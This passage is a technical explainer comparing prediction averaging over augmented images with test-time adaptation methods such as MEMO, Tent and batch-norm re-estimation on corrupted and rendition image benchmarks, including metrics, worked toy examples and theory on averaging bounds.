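# Averaging predictions over augmented images versus adapting the model at test time, under image corruption and renditions

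## The problem, the test sets and the measures

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they work best on pictures that resemble those examples. Accuracy drops, often steeply, when the pictures are grainy, blurred, half hidden by snow, or drawn instead of photographed. Researchers call this mismatch between training and test pictures a distribution shift. The standard test model is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that its error on ordinary ImageNet test photographs is 23.9%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and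 colleagues, 2020) reports that its error averages about 61% on artificially degraded copies of the same photographs.

Better training can narrow that gap. Two other approaches leave training unchanged and act only when the network makes a prediction. Plain averaging makes several altered copies of the test picture, called views, runs the unchanged network on each, and averages the results to get a prediction. Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled test pictures to change the network before it predicts.

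Papers abbreviate both test-time augmentation and test-time adaptation as "TTA". *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) uses it for adaptation and treats test-time augmentation separately as a related topic. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021), which proposes an adaptation method, uses it for the baseline that only averages predictions over augmented images. A row marked "TTA" in a results table can therefore mean either method, and only the paper's definitions show which.

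### What a method may use

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) classifies methods of adapting a network to new data by what they require. Fine-tuning needs labels for the new pictures. Domain adaptation needs the original training data and the new pictures, but no labels for the new pictures. Test-time training changes the original training so that the network also learns a side task, such as recognising how far a picture has been rotated, and then continues training on that task with the test pictures. Fully test-time adaptation needs only the trained network and unlabelled test pictures, as does plain averaging. These limits arise in practice because a developer may release a network without its training data, for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and predictions often cannot wait for the new pictures to be labelled.

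Methods still differ in how many test images they use at once. In the one-image setting, which Zhang and colleagues adopt, the network receives a single image, makes its prediction immediately, and handles the next image independently. In the batch setting, it receives a group of images before making a prediction for any of them. Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting results for one image, for eight, and for all 50,000 images that share a corruption. They argue that many applications supply such groups. For example, a hospital's scanner degrades every image in a similar way, and a car driving through a hailstorm records the same weather in frame after frame.

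In the usual benchmark protocol, every picture in a batch has the same type of corruption at the same strength. A batch of 64 pictures, each of a different object, therefore provides more information about the effects of that corruption than a single picture does. Results for a one-image method and a batch method differ partly because the batch method has this extra information.

Adaptation methods also differ in whether they keep their changes to the network. Episodic methods restore the original network after each image or batch, so the order in which these arrive does not affect the predictions. Online methods keep their changes, so earlier images can improve or worsen later predictions. Tent, proposed by Wang and colleagues, can run either way on the same batches of 64, so batch size does not determine whether a method is episodic or online. Liang and colleagues observe that a method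 built for separate batches becomes online if it reuses what it learned from earlier ones. They also distinguish a third kind of method, which makes several passes over the entire test set before giving any final prediction.

### Class probabilities, entropy and batch normalisation

For each picture the network outputs one number per class. These class probabilities are never negative and sum to one, and the class with the largest is the answer. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

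$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Computing entropy requires no labels, so it can be used at test time. Wang and colleagues found on a corrupted set of small photographs that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and that entropy was higher under stronger corruption.

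That is a statistical tendency, and a network can be confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues also point out that lowering the entropy of one isolated prediction has a trivial solution: giving all the probability to the class that already leads, which leaves the answer unchanged. Using several views of the same picture makes the objective more demanding. Suppose the network is certain that one view shows a cat and equally certain that another shows a dog. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is half cat and half dog, with an entropy of about 0.69. The entropy of the average, called marginal entropy, reaches zero only if the network gives full probability to the same class for every view.

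Some adaptation methods work on a different part of the network. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales the internal signals of a network. For a signal $x$ it computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the signal's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. During training the layer takes the mean and variance from the current batch. Afterwards it uses fixed values that summarise the training data, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for a picture to depend on that picture alone.

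Those stored values cause problems under a shift because they describe the signals that clean photographs produce. Noise or fog changes the signals, so the layer centres and scales them wrongly, and every later layer receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Batch-norm re-estimation replaces the stored values with values computed from test pictures, or mixes the two. It can work with a single picture, since in an image network each mean and variance covers all positions in a feature map (the grid of responses from one filter). But those positions all come from one scene, so the estimate reflects the picture's content as well as its corruption. A larger batch averages out the content better, but it makes the prediction for one picture depend on the others in the batch, a dependence that Ioffe and Szegedy had avoided.

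### Corrupted photographs: ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 algorithmic corruptions to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which imitate low light, the discrete nature of light and bit errors;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
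- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which makes 75 degraded versions of the validation set. Where possible, the corruption varies between images, so no two photographs have the same fog. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions because the aim is to measure how well a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on. Researchers can tune a method's settings on four additional corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter.

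CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions and five severities to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide and belong to ten classes. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) recorded an average accuracy of 86.9% at severity 1 and 56.5% at severity 5 for a standard network without adaptation. Severity levels are comparable only within one corruption. For example, severity 3 brightness is much easier than severity 3 noise.

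In both sets, a single known cause makes each degraded version differ from the clean original, and it affects every image in that version. Statistics pooled over a batch should be most informative in this case.

### Renditions and hard photographs: ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, with no artificial damage. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected the images for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, mainly from Flickr, using searches such as "painting", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid annotators and then graduate students checked the labels. The original ImageNet contains few such pictures because its annotators were told to choose only photographs. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

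The shift in ImageNet-R is less uniform than a corruption. A plush toy and a line drawing, for example, have little in common except that neither has the texture of the real object. But the set as a whole differs from photographs in texture and local detail, and Schneider and colleagues classify its shift as complex but systematic.

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) collected 7,500 unmodified photographs, also from 200 classes, that ResNet-50 misclassifies. They ran two versions of the network on ten crops of each candidate and discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They then selected from the remaining pictures by hand. For dragonflies, the filter reduced 81,413 downloaded pictures to 8,925, which the team narrowed to a varied shortlist of 1,452 and then to a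 final 80. They estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%.

The images in ImageNet-A are hard for many different reasons. Some networks rely on the background, and treat a feeder as evidence of a hummingbird. Others rely too much on colour and texture, or apply a concept too broadly and label a tricycle as a bicycle. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, also describes the underlying causes as diverse. The images share no degradation that a method could detect from a batch, and Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason why methods that rely on many test images can extract so little from the set.

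The filter also makes ResNet-50's own score less informative. Its error on ImageNet-A is close to 100% by construction and can hardly rise, so almost any change to its predictions will correct a few wrong answers. Small gains for a standard ResNet-50 on this set are therefore weak evidence for any method. Networks that start with an error well below 100% give a fairer test, because their error can also rise.

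### Error rate and mean corruption error

The error rate is the percentage of pictures for which the network's top class is wrong. Papers use it for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where they count only the 200 relevant classes, and, averaged over corruptions, for CIFAR-10-C. For ImageNet-C the usual measure is mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

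$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

with both quantities expressed as percentages. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, serves only as a yardstick. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by its errors because some corruptions are harder than others: fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A network worse than AlexNet scores above 100.

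Because mCE divides a model's errors by AlexNet's, mCE points are not percentage points of error. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that, on average over the corruptions, it makes 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet, while it misclassifies about 61% of the pictures. The conversion between the two also depends on the corruption, because AlexNet's error rate varies across corruptions, as the appendix to Schneider and colleagues shows.

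| Group | AlexNet's error rate, averaged over severities (%) |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6, shot 89.4, impulse 92.3 |
| Blur | defocus 82.0, glass 82.6, motion 78.6, zoom 79.8 |
| Weather | snow 86.7, frost 82.7, fog 81.9, brightness 56.5 |
| Digital | contrast 85.3, elastic 64.6, pixelation 71.8, JPEG 60.7 |

Reducing error by one percentage point lowers the corruption error by 1.08 points for impulse noise and by 1.77 points for brightness. Improvements on brightness or JPEG compression lower mCE more than equal improvements on noise. A method that removes one percentage point of error under every corruption lowers mCE by about 1.3 points, so as a rule of thumb, one mCE point corresponds to a little under 0.8 percentage points of error. This is consistent with one of Schneider and colleagues' experiments, in which mCE fell by 14.5 points and accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points.

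Wang and colleagues report unnormalised average error on ImageNet-C, so their figures are far lower than mCE values for the same networks. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix has an average error of 51.7% in their paper and an mCE of 65.3 in Schneider and colleagues'.

### AugMix as a source of views

Plain averaging and marginal entropy both need views, and the usual source in these experiments is AugMix. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed it for training, together with an extra training objective that test-time methods do not need. The recipe for a view starts with three copies of the picture. Each copy passes through a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotation, translation or posterisation (a reduction in the number of colour levels). AugMix then blends the three results with random weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and blends that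 mixture with the original picture $x$:

$$x_{\text{view}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

By default, $m$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the original contributes half of the view on average. A long chain of operations can make an image very unrealistic, and blending in the original keeps the result recognisable.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose AugMix's operations so that they would not copy the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They started from an existing set, removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a patch of the image), and used no noise or blur. A gain on ImageNet-C therefore cannot come from training on its corruptions. The operations also do not undo the corruptions, so an AugMix view of a noisy photograph is distorted and still noisy.

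Augmentations may produce images that look like the test corruptions even when the two sets of operations have no names in common. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured the distance between augmentations and corruptions in a space of visual features and found that similarity correlated strongly with performance. Several recent augmentation schemes did markedly worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun studied augmentation during training, so the finding does not automatically apply to views made at test time, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that gains on ImageNet-C extend to other kinds of corruption.

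## The methods, step by step

Most comparisons between averaging and adaptation involve four methods: plain averaging, MEMO, batch-norm re-estimation and Tent. A small invented example helps to show how they differ. A classifier chooses among three classes, and class 1 is correct. For the original test image and three views of it, the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Input | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Leading class |
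|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| View A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2 |
| View B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 |
| View C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Average of the three views | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 2 |

### Plain averaging

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of the trained network, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the network gives to class $y$ on image $x$. Plain averaging then takes four steps:

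1. Draw $B$ random alterations and apply each one to the test image $x$, which gives the views $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_B$.
2. Run the unchanged network on every view.
3. Average the class probabilities:

$$\bar{p}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}_i)$$

4. Answer with the class whose average probability is largest.

In the example, the network classifies the original image correctly, but averaging makes the prediction wrong. Views A and B both shift probability from class 1 to class 2, while view C leaves the probabilities unchanged. Averaging cancels errors that go in different directions, so it doesn't cancel the errors from A and B.

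Drawing more views would not necessarily help. The averaged prediction estimates the mean prediction over all views the recipe could produce, and a larger $B$ only brings the estimate closer to that mean. If the mean favours class 2, 64 views are more likely than three to give the wrong answer.

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) points out that averaging assumes the network's mean prediction over views is close to its prediction on the unaltered image. This assumption failed badly on medical images only 28 pixels wide, with networks trained on unaltered images. Averaging over 50 views lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 31.6 percentage points. For most combinations, accuracy dropped sharply when a single view replaced the original, and even averaging 100 views did not restore it. This suggests a systematic error, since more views would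 have averaged out a random one. A slight rotation changes a large share of the pixels in images this small, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to what would happen on ImageNet.

Plain averaging varies in which views it uses and how it combines the predictions. *StableTTA* (2026) notes that the evaluations of ResNet and DenseNet, two image networks, used ten simple crops per image, which takes ten times the computation of a single prediction. Zhang and colleagues use AugMix views for their averaging baseline, as they do for MEMO. A majority vote can replace the mean. In the example, class 2 also wins the vote, by two to one. Medeiros found little difference between the mean, a vote and an average weighted by confidence.

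The average can also include the original image. In the example, this raises the average for class 1 to 0.438, still below the 0.475 for class 2. The original's weight is $1/(B+1)$, so it matters most when there are few views. In one of Medeiros's tests, adding the original to a single view reduced the loss of accuracy from 37.0 points to 8.6, but the benefit was smaller with ten or more views.

### MEMO

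MEMO starts with the same views and the same averaged prediction. It then uses the average to change the network, and takes its answer from elsewhere:

1. Compute the averaged prediction $\bar{p}_\theta$ over $B$ views.
2. Compute the marginal entropy, which serves as the loss, the quantity to reduce:

$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\sum_{y} \bar{p}_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \bar{p}_\theta(y \mid x)$$

3. Take one gradient step on all the parameters:

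$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x)$$

4. Run the changed network on the original image and answer with its leading class.
5. Restore the original parameters $\theta$ before the next image arrives.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ measures how fast the loss changes with each parameter. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move in the direction that lowers the loss.

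Zhang and colleagues chose this loss because it rewards both confidence and agreement among the views, whereas averaging the views' separate entropies would reward only confidence. In the example, the mean of the three separate entropies is 0.899 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), and the marginal entropy is 0.918. The difference is only 0.019 because it comes from disagreement among the views, which is mild here. The highest possible entropy for three classes is 1.099.

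The loss does not depend on which class is correct, and a simplified example shows the effect. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that MEMO can adjust only three numbers, one per class, which the network adds to its scores for every input. A gradient step with $\eta = 1$ then changes the scores by +0.018 for class 1, +0.111 for class 2 and −0.130 for class 3. Class 2 gains most because it has the highest average probability, whether or not it is correct.

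After this step, the marginal entropy is 0.888 and the network's prediction on the original image is (0.488, 0.428, 0.084). Class 1 still leads, so MEMO's prediction is correct, but the lead has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06. With $\eta$ above about 2.4, class 2 would overtake class 1 and MEMO would give the same wrong prediction as averaging. A step in a real network changes millions of parameters and affects each input differently, so the learning rates in this toy example do not carry over. But in a real network too, the learning rate limits how far the views can change the prediction on the original image.

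The published settings depend on the network:

| Network | Test sets | Views $B$ | Learning rate $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A | 64 | 0.00025 |
| ResNet-26 | CIFAR-10 and its variants | 32 | 0.005 |

Both networks use ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the update in step 3. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on the additional corruptions reserved for tuning and used them unchanged on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. They also tried two gradient steps, and a rule that skipped the update when marginal entropy was below half its maximum. The rule did slightly worse on the tuning corruptions. One step was enough to improve accuracy and takes less computation than two.

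For each image, plain averaging needs $B$ forward passes, which are runs of the network from input to prediction. MEMO needs the same $B$ passes, a backward pass to compute the gradient, and one more forward pass to make the final prediction.

### Batch-norm re-estimation

Batch-norm re-estimation needs neither views nor gradients. It changes only the mean and variance that each batch-normalisation layer uses to centre and scale its signals. Schneider and colleagues combine the stored training values, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, with values from $n$ test images, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$:

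$$w = \frac{n}{N+n}, \qquad \bar{\mu} = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the test values, and the stored values have the remaining weight, $N/(N+n)$. The stored values count as if they came from $N$ images, so $N$ is a pseudo sample size. A very large $N$ leaves the network as it was, and $N = 0$ discards the stored values. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 test images are available, because statistics from so few images are unreliable.

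The layers update in order during a forward pass. When an early layer uses new statistics, the input to the next layer changes, and that layer computes its own test statistics from the changed input. The network's learned weights do not change.

Suppose one filter's signal had mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and noise in the test images raises the mean to 1.7 and the variance to 2.7. The table shows the values the layer would use under different settings. The last column shows the normalised value of a signal of 1.7, which should be 0 because 1.7 is now the mean.

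| Setting | Weight of test values | Mean used | Variance used | Normalised value of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-estimation | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1.70 |
| One image, $N = 16$ | 5.9% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 256 images, $N = 256$ | 50% | 0.85 | 1.85 | 0.62 |
| Any batch, $N = 0$ | 100% | 1.70 | 2.70 | 0 |

With one image and $N = 16$, the stored values keep a weight of 16/17, so the values used in each layer change only a little, though small changes can add up over dozens of layers. Zhang and colleagues use this setting for single-image batch-norm re-estimation. Their batch version uses 256 images with $N = 256$, which weights the training and test values equally.

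In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) use the option in the last row. They recompute the statistics on each test batch and ignore the stored ones, which takes a one-line code change. They used batches of 100 images for ImageNet-C and 500 for CIFAR-10-C. Results called "BN adaptation" can therefore come from quite different mixtures, so a fair comparison requires knowing both $N$ and $n$.

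MEMO includes single-image batch-norm re-estimation by default when the network has batch-normalisation layers. The network uses the adjusted statistics both to process the views and to make the final prediction. Zhang and colleagues chose this default because re-estimation generally improved MEMO's performance in their experiments and never reduced it. They left it out for a large network pretrained on billions of Instagram images, where single-image re-estimation was harmful. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO consists of the gradient step alone because their ResNet-26 uses group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Group normalisation computes its statistics from each image separately and stores none.

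On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with MEMO benefits by default from both re-estimated statistics and the entropy step, while the plain-averaging baseline has neither. The gap between MEMO and averaging therefore reflects both components. Single-image re-estimation alone is a more informative baseline for measuring the effect of entropy minimisation.

### Tent

Tent combines batch-norm re-estimation with an entropy step. It uses only the test batch for the statistics, so $N = 0$, and then tunes the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ that follow normalisation in each layer. In its standard online form, it handles each batch as follows:

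1. Run the batch through the network, and compute a new mean and variance in every batch-normalisation layer.
2. Give the leading class for each image as its answer.
3. Compute the mean entropy of the predictions for the $n$ images in the batch:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

4. Take one gradient step on all the scales and shifts, and keep the result for the next batch.

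Tent averages the prediction entropies of different images in a batch, whereas MEMO averages the predictions for several views of one image and takes the entropy of that average. Aiming for a confident average makes sense in MEMO because all views of one image should receive the same label. In Tent, a batch may contain a dog, a bus and a teapot, and a confident average would require the network to put all of them in one class.

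Tent computes entropy separately for each image, so each image's contribution favours the class the model already considers most likely. Wang and colleagues rely on shared parameters to make this useful. Tent uses one set of scales and shifts for every image in the batch, so it cannot sharpen each prediction independently.

In this example, the choice of loss determines which class is favoured. In the toy network, the entropy of the original image's prediction falls fastest with score changes of +0.125 for class 1, +0.011 for class 2 and −0.136 for class 3. Tent's loss therefore favours class 1, which is correct for this image, while MEMO's favours class 2. If the original image instead gave a wrong answer and most views gave the right one, MEMO's loss would favour the right class and Tent's the wrong one.

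Wang and colleagues update only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. They do this because the network's parameters are the only information about the training data left at test time, and changing them freely could destroy what the network has learned. MEMO changes every parameter, but it takes a single step and then discards the result. Online Tent keeps its changes, so on one corrupted version of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, batches of 64 give 782 successive updates, each building on the previous ones.

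For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues use batches of 64, a learning rate of 0.00025 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For the smaller datasets, they use batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.001 and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Later studies sometimes change these values. Guha Majumdar and Saha, for example, ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 200.

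Standard Tent makes its predictions for each batch before the gradient step, so the step helps only later batches. This order avoids a second forward pass. Episodic Tent must run the batch through the network again after the update, because the reset would otherwise discard the update before it could affect any predictions. Wang and colleagues also describe an offline version, which first updates the network on the test set and then makes all its predictions.

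### What changes, the readout and the images needed

The methods differ in what they change in the network, what they base their final prediction on, and how many test images they need at once. These differences affect how their results should be interpreted.

| Method | What changes | Source of the answer | Images needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Nothing | Average over views | 1 |
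| MEMO | All parameters, plus batch-norm statistics where present | Original image | 1 |
| Single-image batch-norm re-estimation | Batch-norm statistics, slightly | Original image | 1 |
| Batch batch-norm re-estimation | Batch-norm statistics, by half or more in the settings above | Original images | A batch, such as 256 |
| Tent | Batch-norm statistics, scales and shifts | Original images | A batch, usually 64 |

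The source of the final answer is the readout. It is easy to overlook, because papers tend to describe MEMO as averaging with an added adaptation step. MEMO also switches the readout from the views back to the original image. The two choices are independent, since one could adapt the network and then average its predictions over views. In the toy example, with a learning rate of 1, the four combinations give:

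| Network | Readout: original image | Readout: average over views |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (0.500, 0.400, 0.100), correct | (0.417, 0.500, 0.083), wrong |
| After one MEMO step | (0.488, 0.428, 0.084), correct | (0.402, 0.528, 0.069), wrong |

In this example, whether the answer is right depends only on the readout. MEMO beats plain averaging, even though its gradient step made the correct class less likely under both readouts. A reader who saw only the results for averaging and MEMO would credit adaptation for an improvement that came from predicting on the original image. The numbers are invented and are not evidence about real networks, but they show why comparing only these two methods cannot identify the source of a gain.

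The readout probably matters on corrupted images because plain averaging predicts from AugMix views, which are more heavily damaged than the test image, while MEMO uses those views only to adjust the network and then predicts from the test image. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage of MEMO. The disadvantage is that MEMO makes a single prediction, so it lacks the steadying effect of averaging when the views make independent errors.

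### Hybrids

Some methods combine views and adaptation in other ways. The best known, CoTTA, is designed for streams in which the type of corruption keeps changing (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022, *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*). CoTTA keeps two copies of the network. The "student" learns from each test batch, and the "teacher" supplies the targets the student learns to match. The teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's.

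For each image, CoTTA first checks how confident the original, unadapted network is. If confidence is high, the target is the teacher's prediction on the unaltered image. If it is low, the target is the teacher's average prediction over 32 augmented views. Wang, Fink and colleagues average only on low-confidence images because they observed that random alterations could reduce performance on confident ones. A gradient step on all the student's parameters then moves the student's prediction toward the target. Finally, CoTTA resets about 1% of the student's weights, chosen at random, to their original values to limit drift. CoTTA outputs the teacher's prediction on the unaltered image, so the averaged prediction affects later outputs only through training.

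The evidence that averaging helps CoTTA is mixed. Averaged targets lowered the error from 18.3% to 17.4% in the original experiments on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, before random resets were added. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) later compared 32 views with a single random view on much longer streams. Using 32 views gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but similar accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The single view was also augmented, so this comparison tests the effect of averaging rather than augmentation. On the larger ImageNet images, CoTTA seems to gain little from the 31 extra forward passes.

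*SITA* (2021) instead uses altered copies of one image to improve batch-normalisation statistics. The copies pass through the network together with the original, and each batch-normalisation layer estimates its mean and variance from all of them. The original has its own weight so that unusual copies cannot dominate the estimate. The copies give each layer more data, though still from a single scene.

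*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) adds averaging over views to existing methods such as Tent. Its system, SAFER, measures how well the network's internal features for each view agree with those for the other views, drops the view that agrees least, and weights the rest by their agreement. SAFER then adapts the network using the weighted average in place of the single prediction in the loss, and also uses that average as the final answer. Koziak and Guo built SAFER for streams that contain deliberately manipulated images, so its views always include smoothing or filtering to weaken the manipulation.

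## What can be proved about averaging and entropy minimisation

On some measures, averaging over views provably does at least as well as predicting from one randomly chosen view. Users of plain averaging usually want it to do at least as well as predicting from the original image, but guaranteeing this requires an extra condition that corrupted images with AugMix views do not meet. Proofs about entropy minimisation have a similar limitation, because they mostly concern the averaged prediction, while MEMO makes its final prediction from the original image.

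### Jensen's bound on the average

Log loss measures how much probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. For one image it is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero when the correct class has all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The function $-\log$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. For $B$ views this gives

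$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}_i)\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}_i)$$

The left side is the log loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the mean log loss of the views. The bound holds for every network, every image and every set of views, whether or not the views are independent. In the three-class example above, the views have log losses of 0.80, 1.20 and 0.69, with a mean of 0.90. The averaged prediction has a log loss of 0.88.

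Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, set out this bound for any convex loss and any group of predictions. The average is therefore never worse than the worst member of the group. They also prove that adding members never raises the expected loss, provided that the members are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Views drawn at random from one recipe are exchangeable, so the expected log loss with 64 AugMix views is no higher than with 32, and no higher with 32 than with one. They show why the condition matters with a case where a third prediction duplicates one of the first two. Adding it unbalances the average and cannot lower the expected loss.

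Jensen's inequality does not show how large the gain from averaging is, but for squared error the gain can be calculated exactly. The error of the averaged prediction equals the mean error of the individual predictions minus their mean squared distance from the average. Averaging therefore helps most when the predictions differ widely and each is still fairly accurate. Kimura (2024) applies this formula to augmented views in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, and also proves that averaging $m$ views divides the expected squared error by $m$ if their errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated.

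That second result describes an ideal case. Kimura expects the views' errors to be highly correlated because all the views pass through the same network. The theorem requires uncorrelated errors, meaning that the product of two views' errors averages to zero. Class probabilities cannot meet this requirement, because softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1. On every view, the network therefore gives too little probability to the correct class and too much to each of the others. For any given class, the errors on two views of an image always have the same sign, so their product is positive.

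Correlation between the views' errors limits the gain from averaging. If the errors have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two views, the expected squared error of the average over $m$ views is $\rho + (1-\rho)/m$ times that of one view. With 64 views and no correlation, the error falls by 98%. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls by just under 10%, and the reduction stays below 10% however many views are added.

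### Why the bound does not cover the original image

In the example, the network's log loss is 0.69 on the original image and averages 0.90 over the views. The averaged prediction has a loss of 0.88, which is better than the views' mean but worse than the original. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, which compares the averaged prediction's loss only with the views' mean loss. If the views are harder to classify than the original, averaging improves on the original only when it lowers the loss by more than that difference.

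In *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) study CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They show in an appendix that the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the mean loss of the augmented views, for any loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. They then assume, without justifying it, that the views' mean expected loss equals the expected loss on original images, and conclude that averaging is at least as good as ordinary prediction. This conclusion follows only if the views are as easy to classify as the originals.

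Farina and colleagues measured a case where this fails. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP classified 42.01% of the originals correctly but only 35.21% of the views. On ImageNet and four related test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the error rate on views stayed close to the original rate or fell. The views were random crops and mirror images, and only the 10% on which CLIP was most confident were kept, so the result does not apply to unfiltered AugMix views.

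*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) gives a condition under which the comparison with the original does come out in favour of averaging. The condition, exact invariance, is that altered data have the same distribution as unaltered data. Under it, averaging an estimator over the alterations never raises its expected loss, for any convex loss. For a classifier the condition has to cover images together with their labels, and the argument is then short:

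$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{loss of average}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{mean loss of views}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{loss on originals}]$$

The first relation follows from Jensen's inequality and the second from invariance. Mirror images of ordinary photographs nearly satisfy this invariance, since a dog is about as likely to face left as right. AugMix views of a noisy photograph do not, because a noisy photograph that has also lost colour levels and been rotated is not typical of the test set. The expected loss is then usually higher on the views than on the original images, and averaging helps only if the gain from Jensen's inequality exceeds this increase.

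### Lower loss and fewer errors

Even a proven reduction in log loss would not guarantee a lower error rate. The error on one image is 0 or 1, depending on which class has the highest probability. This function of the probabilities is not convex, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to it.

A result from Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, makes the difference visible. They consider two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$, and average the answer on the original image with the answer on one view. Their measure of risk is a quarter of the squared error, so a correct answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and a tie, where the two answers disagree, costs 1/4. Let $e$ be the error rate on originals, $e_A$ the error rate on views, and $d$ the share of images on which the two answers differ. In these terms their decomposition is

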